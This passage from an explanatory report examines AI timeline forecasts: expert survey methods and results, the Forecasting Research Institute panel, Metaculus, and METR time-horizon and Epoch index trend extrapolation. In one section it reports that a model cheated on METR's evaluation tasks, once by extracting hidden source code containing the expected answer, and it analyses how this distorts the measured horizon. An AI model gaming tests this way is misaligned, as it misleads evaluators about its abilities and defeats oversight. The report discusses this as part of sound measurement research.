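- **Probability form.** How likely is the milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years? For HLMI the last figure was 40 years, because of a mistake in an early survey that the researchers kept so that results stayed comparable.

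Either form gives three points on a respondent's curve. The researchers then found the closest gamma curve to those points by adjusting two numbers, its shape and its scale. For example, if someone answers 5, 20 and 50 years in the year form, a curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years fits almost exactly, reaching 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53. If a respondent wrote "never", the researchers entered 100 million years.

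Finally, they averaged the curves. If $F_i(t)$ is the probability that respondent $i$ gives to arrival by year $t$, the combined forecast of $n$ respondents is

$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t),$$

and the date in the headlines is the year in which $\bar F(t)$ reaches 50%.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much these steps matter. The gamma curve often fits badly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't usually pass through three points. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. But when Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three points, the combined forecast barely changed.

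The averaging method matters much more. Suppose five people give a milestone a 2%, 5%, 10%, 90% and 98% chance of arriving by 2050. The mean is 41% and the median is 10%. The mean is reasonable if any of the five might be right and nobody knows which. The median gives the middle opinion and ignores how extreme the others are. Real answers about full automation of labour are similarly split. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group of respondents with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near one. A combined forecast of 50% around those years therefore reflects a divided field, in which few people think the chances are even. He preferred the median, but had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

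### Four surveys

In 2016, AI Impacts sent its first survey to authors from two conferences, and 352 of the 1,634 people contacted replied (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The 2022 survey put almost all of the same questions to authors from the same two conferences (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the fourth survey's main results.

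| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 |

(Some publications give 2059 for the 2022 survey, which is 2022 plus the 37 years.)

The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years over the next fourteen months, during which ChatGPT launched. A change in who answered probably doesn't explain the jump. The 2023 survey added four venues, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the two original conferences gave an HLMI date within about three months of the date given by the others.

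It is less clear what the respondents had learned. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both asked about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay, and the forecast dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier on average. Compared with 2016, respondents dated 15 of 18 tasks later, even though they dated HLMI earlier. If they had based the HLMI date on the tasks it includes, the task dates and the HLMI date should have moved in the same direction. It seems more likely that many respondents felt AI was moving faster in general and applied this to HLMI without reconsidering the individual tasks.

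The combined forecast is also much less certain than a single date suggests. According to Adamczewski, the 2023 forecast gives a 20% chance of HLMI by 2031 and an 80% chance by 2110. The researchers agreed no more in 2023 than in 2022. Charts of the survey show a narrower confidence interval for 2023 only because the larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average opinion.

The 2042 date is the newest in the series, but AI Impacts published it 21 months after the respondents gave their answers. They answered one month before the date Dominski and colleagues use for the wide use of reasoning models at work, and more than a year before their date for agents. The survey therefore can't show how researchers responded to either development.

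### The effect of the question form

The two forms of the question give different dates, although they concern the same curve and should roughly agree. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 (after 17 years) in the year form and by 2057 (after 34 years) in the probability form. Grace and colleagues reported 2047 because they gave each form to half of the respondents.

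The difference is also visible in the raw answers, before anyone fits a curve. These are the median answers that Adamczewski lists for 2023:

| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% | 10% |

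When asked how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to reach a given probability, the median respondent answered 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance. When asked instead for the probability of HLMI within a given number of years, the median respondent gave a 10% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 40 years, twice as long in both cases.

The survey doesn't show why this happens, but respondents may take the numbers in the question as a hint. Someone who sees "10, 20 and 40 years" may assume that the researchers consider this a sensible range and spread her probabilities across it, whereas someone who has to supply the years can choose three that are all soon. Neither form is more neutral, because one gives respondents the years and the other gives them the probabilities. The effect has appeared in every survey that compared the forms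 (2016, 2022 and 2023), so it isn't chance.

Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing within a single definition can shift dates by 10 to 15 years. The 17-year difference here is slightly larger than that, and also larger than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That change is still real, because both surveys used the same mix of forms, and even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined answer in 2022. The trends in this series are therefore more trustworthy than any of its dates.

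### The gap between tasks and occupations

The gap between HLMI and full automation of labour is much bigger and harder to explain. HLMI covers every task, while full automation of labour covers every occupation and is reached once machines could be built to do any job better and more cheaply than people. The survey's definitions of both exclude anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

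Given these wordings, full automation should come no later than HLMI. If machines can do every task, they can do all the tasks in a surgeon's or plumber's job, and therefore the whole job. The condition for full automation is also slightly easier to meet, since it requires only that the machines *could be built*. Yet the 2023 respondents as a group put full automation 69 years later than HLMI, and the order was the same in all four surveys.

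The gap doesn't come from differences between the two groups of respondents or from the way their answers were combined. Grace and colleagues assigned people to the two questions at random, and with 1,714 and 774 usable answers, chance can't produce a gap this large. The raw medians in the table above already differ by 50 years at the 50% level.

Grace and colleagues point out that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. This could matter a little, but it can't account for much of the gap. The median answers for the next 20 years were 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation. Suppose that a disruption of probability $d$ explained the whole difference and made full automation impossible. Then

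$$0.30 \times (1 - d) = 0.02, \quad \text{so} \quad d \approx 0.93.$$

For this explanation to hold, respondents would have to think that a major disruption of science is about 93% likely within 20 years, or even more likely if some automation could happen after the disruption. This estimate is rough because it treats the medians of two groups as one person's beliefs, but it is so extreme that a better calculation would not make the explanation plausible.

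The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before the question on full automation, respondents estimated when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would be automated. They then named a job they expected to be among the last automated, and estimated a date for that too. The most common suggestions were in computing and mathematics, close to their own field. Respondents therefore had a specific hard-to-automate job in mind when they reached the question on full automation. Those who got the HLMI question did not answer these earlier questions, and "every task" may have made them think of an average task rather than the hardest one.

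But in the 2023 results, respondents gave even single occupations, such as surgeon and AI researcher, later dates than HLMI, which covers all tasks. The job that is hardest to automate therefore can't be the whole explanation. This suggests that the word "occupation" changes how people think. They may believe a job includes things no task list does, such as responsibility for results, unusual situations and dealings with colleagues. Or they may consider whether a hospital would really replace its surgeons, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

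Respondents may also read "every task" as "nearly every task", and an older survey suggests that this could make a large difference. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI could automate given shares of the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of these tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50 years, so the last nine percentage points added 25 years. If some people answer the HLMI question with 90% in mind and the occupation question with 100%, a gap of several decades is unsurprising.

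The best explanation is probably a combination of question order and a looser reading of "every task". AI Impacts could test this fairly easily by omitting the questions on single occupations for half of the respondents and asking some people about both milestones on the same page.

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far they thought their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. An area that had covered a fifth of the distance in five years would need another 20 at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for full automation. This gives the HLMI date some support, but an area such as speech recognition can reach human level while machines still can't do most jobs.

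Adamczewski suggests combining the two milestones into one forecast, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He found that the HLMI date gets far more publicity than the other, and a combined figure would stop people from quoting only the date they prefer. But 2073 is a compromise between two contradictory answers, and few respondents may believe it, so it is better to report both dates and the contradiction between them.

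### An expert panel and an open platform

AI Impacts invites a new set of authors to each survey. The Forecasting Research Institute puts regular questions to a standing panel of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. It also asks members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. A panel can show whether the same people have changed their minds. It also helps to separate disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the combined forecast to each.

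Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (as of 2025) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
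- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year they expected this, assuming it happens. The median expert answered 80% to the first question and 2050 to the second, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

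The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century. To get an outright probability, one has to multiply by 80%:

| By | If AGI comes before 2100 | Outright |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

So the experts' answers imply an unconditional probability of roughly 40% by 2050. If the probability between 2050 and 2065 is spread evenly, the conditional probability reaches 62.5% around 2057, which brings the unconditional probability to 50%.

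These figures are only an illustration, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers and may come from different people. Take three imaginary panellists:

| Panellist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | Outright by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| Second | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Third | 30% | 50% | 15% |

Multiplying the medians of the first two columns, 80% and 50%, gives 40%, but the median of the panellists' own outright probabilities is 16%. With other answers, multiplying the medians could give a figure that is too low instead of too high. The institute could avoid this error by multiplying each panellist's answers before taking the median.

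The panel's milestone is easier than HLMI in most respects. It leaves out physical work, allows the system to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job, and lets it cost more than a person. Yet the panel's date is later, 2050 against 2042, although the panel answered 16 months after the AI Impacts respondents and had seen much more progress. The requirement that the system be on sale and that half of the panel agree about it would add some delay, which could explain part of the gap. Another part could come from the panel's membership, or from the use of medians where AI Impacts uses means. Differences in definition alone can't explain the gap, because most of them would make the panel's date earlier.

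Metaculus is a website where anyone can register a forecast and revise it later. Its main AGI question asks when a developer will announce the first general AI system. To qualify, a single system must pass a long adversarial Turing test, do well on exam questions across many subjects, write programs, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. Grace and colleagues note that the median forecast was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in early 2025. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's own list of AGI questions gave the date as October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters. The date was August 2028 for a second question, on "weakly general" AI, which sets lower standards and has no robotics test.

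A system could pass the main Metaculus test without being able to do most jobs, so Metaculus's forecast of 2032 and the panel's forecast of 2050 are compatible in principle. Metaculus fixes its tests in advance, so there should be less argument about whether a system has passed them than about whether machines can do "every task". Metaculus forecasters also differ from the panel in that they choose which questions to answer, and those who choose AGI questions may be the ones who find AGI plausible soon.

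A much smaller survey, run by Cybernews from 1 to 9 October 2026, produced even earlier estimates. It asked 103 researchers who had published on AI or machine learning. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Together, these groups make up about two-thirds of respondents. But Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. "A wide range" is a far lower bar than "every task", and current systems could reasonably be said to meet it. The sample is also too small for the exact percentages to mean much.

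### Who answers, and what they gain

With a response rate of 15%, people with strong views about AGI may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that critics underestimate how robust the method is, and the 2023 survey provides some evidence for this. Its invitation described the topic only vaguely, as the future of AI progress. Grace and colleagues also compared samples of people who replied and people who didn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. Citation counts had no significant effect on HLMI dates, so the shortage of well-known researchers probably had little effect on the forecasts. Region mattered more, since respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and people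 in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply.

Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Grace and colleagues rightly take this as a sign that campaigners did not dominate the sample. But it also means that most of the answers came from people who had not thought very hard about the question, and knowing how to train a neural network doesn't by itself make someone good at estimating dates decades ahead. The lack of prior thought could be why the question's wording affects the answers so much.

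The December 2024 survey has a more serious gap. Its response rate fell to 10%, with 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, and AI Impacts kept 1,580 of those replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio adds that the survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts uses to compile its invitation list. These staff have seen unreleased systems, which would help them forecast, but they also have a financial interest in the belief that their products will soon be very capable. Murphy and colleagues found that most of their panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings, so including more company staff would probably make the survey's dates earlier, though not necessarily more accurate.

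Earlier surveys had the opposite problem of drawing many respondents from groups likely to believe in artificial general intelligence. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, report a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2040 to 2050. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that 72 of that survey's 170 respondents came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, and only 29 were among the 100 most-cited authors in AI. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the choice of conference also had a significant effect on every forecast, and attendees of the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates with less uncertainty.

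None of these surveys can reward accurate AGI forecasts within a useful time. AI Impacts pays $50 for 16 minutes of attention, and a respondent who writes "20 years" without thinking earns as much as one who spends the full time on it. Short-range questions partly solve this, because they resolve soon enough to show who forecasts well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judged that superforecasters had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months more than AI experts had, so a good forecasting record in geopolitics may not carry over to AI.

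### Whether AGI is always 15 to 25 years away

Sceptics often dismiss these surveys by saying that experts have always expected AGI in 15 to 25 years, which is soon enough to attract funding but far enough away that people will forget the prediction. If that were true, the predicted date would move one year later every year, and the surveys would contain no information about AI.

The surveys don't fit this claim. Respondents in 2012 and 2013 expected high-level machine intelligence in roughly 27 to 38 years, and those in 2016 expected it in 45. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019, which worded the milestone slightly differently and gave a date of 2060, about 41 years away. Only the two latest AI Impacts surveys, at 24 and 18 years, fall inside the supposed window. Between the 2016 and December 2024 surveys, the expected wait fell by 27 years. Eight years of that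 drop are due to the passage of time, and the other 19 reflect a change of opinion, which moved the expected date from 2061 to 2042.

Some results do fall in the window. The 2018 respondents gave 25 years for 90% of tasks, and the panel's conditional date of 2050 was 24 years away in 2026. But the same respondents gave 50 years for 99% of tasks, so the same survey can support or contradict the claim, depending on which definition is used. Estimates for full automation of labour have never come close to the window, at 122 years in 2016 and 74 years in December 2024.

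A better objection is that researchers revise their dates in response to the news instead of anticipating it. People who answered in 2016 and again in the 2019 survey moved their combined date from 2062 to 2076, although the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. In 2022 researchers still gave almost the same HLMI date as in 2016. The large revision came only after ChatGPT had made the abilities of language models widely known. A planner who relied on the 2022 survey would have had to cut the expected wait by about a third only fourteen months later, and nothing in that survey indicated that such a revision was coming.

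## Extrapolating measured trends

Trend extrapolation forecasts AI progress from measurements rather than from the opinions that surveys collect. A forecaster records how well successive AI systems perform, plots the results against time and extends the line. She still has to decide what to measure, which years to include and whether the trend will continue, but other people can check her measurements and see exactly where they disagree with her.

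The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the main measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a given success rate.

### How METR measures a time horizon

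Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the shortest, which takes a person about three seconds, the model picks the shell script out of four file names. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing stock trades by a factor of 30.

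The researchers paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as each task's length. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) They then tested each model about eight times on every task, with software that let it run commands, and counted each attempt as a success or a failure.

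Models succeed less often on longer tasks. To summarise this in one number, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% to 0%, to each model's results. If $t$ is the length of a task, the chance of success is

$$p(t) = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The fit chooses two numbers for each model. One is $h$, the 50% time horizon, since a task of length $t = h$ gives $p = 1/2$. The other is $\beta$, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

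The horizon at any other success rate $p$ comes from the same curve:

$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

For a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and $\beta = 1$, this gives:

| Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 95% | 51 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |

The first two rows are realistic. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a $\beta$ between about 0.8 and 1. The last two rows only show what the formula implies. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

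A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours, and agents usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the odds on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

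### From a horizon to a date

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. For o3, released in April 2025, it was about 110 minutes. On a logarithmic scale the models in between lie close to a straight line, so the horizon has grown exponentially, with a doubling time of 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). If the horizon is $H_0$ now and doubles every $D$ days, then after $t$ days it is

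$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/D},$$

and the wait until it reaches a target $H^*$ is $D \times \log_2(H^*/H_0)$.

Kwa and colleagues chose one working month, or 167 hours, as their target. New employees often start to be useful after about a month, so a system with a one-month horizon might be able to learn how a company works, as a new employee does.

The starting value is 16 hours, roughly where METR's scale ends and where it placed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. The target is 10.4 times as long, which is 3.4 doublings. The doubling time depends on which models go into the fit. In January 2026, METR (2026) published a revised version of the measure with 228 tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The table shows how many months it would take to reach the target at each doubling time, from starting values of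 8, 16 and 32 hours.

| Starting horizon | 89 days (since 2024) | 131 days (since 2023) | 196 days (since 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 13 | 19 | 28 |
| 16 hours | 10 | 15 | 22 |
| 32 hours | 7 | 10 | 15 |

Extrapolating from a 16-hour horizon gives a one-month horizon in early 2027, mid-2027 or early 2028, a spread of 12 months that depends on the fitting period. Halving or doubling the starting value shifts each date by one doubling time, or three to six and a half months.

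Errors in the doubling time mattered more when models were further from the target. Kwa and colleagues started from o1's horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a month, and used a doubling time of 218 days. At that rate, models would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. Doubling the doubling time would have added another 4.8 years, while halving the starting horizon would have added only 0.6 years. With 3.4 doublings left, a large error in the starting horizon now matters more relative to the total wait. If the true horizon were a tenth of the measured one, the wait would roughly double.

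No fitting period is clearly best. The longest includes the most models but gives a lot of weight to systems very unlike current ones. The shortest is closest to the present but depends on few models, and Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in their 2024–2025 trend because it included only seven. The estimate also depends on the tasks used. For the period since 2023, METR's old task suite gave a doubling time of 165 days, and the new suite gave 131.

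The 2025 projection put the one-month horizon in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. That interval covers noise in the data, such as the limited number of tasks and models, but not future changes in the trend or differences between the tests and real work, which Kwa and colleagues considered the larger sources of uncertainty. They noted that the date could be in 2027 or even late 2026 if the 2024–2025 trend continued.

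### Where the measurements become unreliable

METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The logistic fit needs tasks that a model often fails, and few such tasks are left. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of those, and the other lengths are estimates. The uncertainty was already large for weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes with an interval from 170 to 729.

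Small decisions in the analysis also have larger effects near the top of the scale. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that limits extreme estimates. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it delays a projected date by one to two months. The January doubling times predate the correction, so they are slightly too short, probably by only a few days.

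The human times are another source of error. METR treats each one as exactly known, although it may come from a handful of successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all tasks equally changes the horizons but not the doubling time. However, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make those tasks seem too short and could change the doubling time.

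Cheating is a newer problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR concluded that the model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how it treated attempts to cheat.

An invented case shows why. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 12-hour tasks, of which four succeed honestly, three succeed by cheating and three fail. With $\beta = 1$, and with these attempts as the only data, the horizon could be any of the following:

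| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 40% | 8 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 57% | 16 hours |
| Count it as success | 70% | 28 hours |

None of these is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so the first row may understate its ability. The last row counts work that no employer would accept.

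By September METR was testing in other ways. For Claude Opus 5.5, it used five separate tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget (METR, 2026). On 20 November it published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an account in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. It also reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding.

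### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A forecaster can check the horizon trend against the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which doesn't use human working times. The index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together from the pattern of results, so forecasters can compare two models' scores even if the models weren't given the same tests. This is useful because, as Sarma and colleagues note, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so no single test covers the whole period.

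In data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Its more recent estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian press report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

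A point on this index has no everyday meaning. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique from November 2026, cites a rule of thumb that connects it to METR's measure: about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. On that rule,

$$\frac{14 \text{ points a year}}{5 \text{ points per doubling}} = 2.8 \text{ doublings a year},$$

or one doubling every 130 days. The rate before April 2024, about eight points a year, would give one every seven to eight months. Both results are close to METR's doubling times, and the first favours the middle column of the projection table. This is weaker support than it seems, because the rule of thumb comes from the models in METR's own sample. If the true figure were four or six points per doubling, the recent doubling time would be 104 or 156 days.

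Like METR's tasks, the benchmarks in the ECI mostly have answers that a computer can check, so a steady rise in the index may overstate progress on work that can't be checked this way. Combining many benchmarks reduces the effect of flaws in individual ones, but it doesn't correct this flaw because they all share it.

### Whether a faster trend will last

METR's time horizon and Epoch's capabilities index both suggest that progress sped up around 2024. Extending the earlier trend would have underestimated the progress that followed, but a forecaster who switches to every steeper trend will sometimes mistake a temporary burst for a lasting change.

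Kwa and colleagues suggest that growth sped up because, from about 2024, companies increasingly trained models to take many actions in a row and rewarded them for the final result. If developers can keep extending this method, the faster growth may continue. If it mainly produced easy early gains, growth will slow once those gains run out. Limits on computing power could also slow the trend, while AI systems that speed up AI research could accelerate it.

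By late 2026 the evidence favoured a lasting change. The newer ECI estimates, 14 and 16.4 points a year, are far above the pace before April 2024, with no sign of a return to it. The 196-day doubling time is therefore better as a cautious case than as a best guess for the next year or two. The 89-day figure is harder to justify as a best guess, because it is based on the fewest models and has no comparable support from the ECI.

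A possible second acceleration is much less certain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on the company's own capability index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the horizon's growth sped up by the same factor, its doubling time would fall from 131 days to about 69, and the wait for a one-month horizon from 15 months to about eight.

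Forecasting on that basis would be premature. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the interpretation. METR warned that the index covers easily verified tasks and that growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look like a bigger change. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. A company that starts behind can improve its models faster than the industry's best models improve, and OpenAI's pace of 16.4 points a year is not close to a doubling. However, METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, although it was not confident in that conclusion.

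### From test tasks to real work

All these projections are of performance on tests. Using them to forecast what AI will do in a workplace requires assuming either that the tests resemble the work or that the difference between them stays constant.

The test tasks clearly differ from most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the chart is nearly worthless as evidence about automating office work, because the tasks are contrived and the human times come from a small, biased sample. Kwa and colleagues had already listed many of the differences: a computer scores every task, none involves other people or agents, and few punish a single mistake. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* objects that the chart covers only software and that a 50% success rate is a low bar for a tool people rely on.

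Marcus is right about reliability, but the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days in the 2025 data, almost the same rate as the 50% horizon. A stricter standard therefore delays the date but doesn't stop progress. From an 80% horizon of four hours, reaching one month takes 5.4 doublings, or 16, 23 or 35 months at the three doubling times.

METR has a similar reply to the objection that its tasks are unrealistic. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty and a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both messy and tidy tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to areas such as self-driving and using ordinary computer programs, and found exponential growth there too, though the horizons differed a lot. On this evidence, models are worse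 at real work than at test tasks, but are improving at it in a similar way.

The size of the gap depends partly on whose time is used to measure it. In a small test with changes to METR's own code, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Writing simple comments in ten files took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half. Models failed at this task in all 30 attempts. METR bases its horizons on the times of people who are new to the material. If the same ratio held in general, a 16-hour horizon would correspond to about one to three hours of an experienced employee's work. The ratio may be smaller for METR's main tasks, which require little background knowledge.

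The best test of whether the gap stays constant comes from data inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeed on its researchers' actual tasks. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied a lot by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

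Naam estimates from such data that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. His estimate for Google is about nine minutes. Benchmark-based estimates for the same success rate are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A constant 33-fold gap would put real work about five doublings, or 15 to 32 months, behind the benchmarks. But Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. If he is right, the benchmark trend can't be defended on the grounds that real work is on the same path.

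OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. The table applies METR's formula to the two rates for each month, using the logarithmic midpoint of each range (2.8 and 5.7 hours) as the task length.

| 2026 | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's benchmark trend since 2023, but the 80% horizon hardly moved. Agents became much better at long tasks, but their failures now depend less on task length. This supports both Naam's observation about 80% success and the view that real capability is growing quickly.

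The 50% figures are more reliable than the 80% figures, which lie far below the two-hour lower limit of the data and change a lot with small errors. If the October rate for the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would move by only about five minutes. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. Success rates would understate the improvement if researchers began to delegate harder work, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

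The real-work figures so far suggest that progress is much delayed but has not stopped. They are weakest as evidence about tasks whose results nobody can check quickly. In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Forecasters can therefore apply the horizon trend most confidently to work with a clear test of success, and much less confidently to choosing a research direction.

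### Smooth trends and distinct stages

A smooth trend is compatible with distinct stages because people respond to thresholds. Suppose an employer will hand over half-day jobs only if an agent succeeds at 80% of them. While the 80% horizon grows from one hour to two, she delegates none of these jobs. When it doubles again to four hours, she can delegate many of them. Her company has entered an "agent" stage, although the horizon grew at the same pace throughout.

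A new stage can also change the slope of a trend. The horizon grew faster after 2024, possibly because of the training methods behind reasoning models and agents. Such a change would appear on a chart as a bend rather than a jump, and with only a few models on each side, nobody could say exactly where the bend was.

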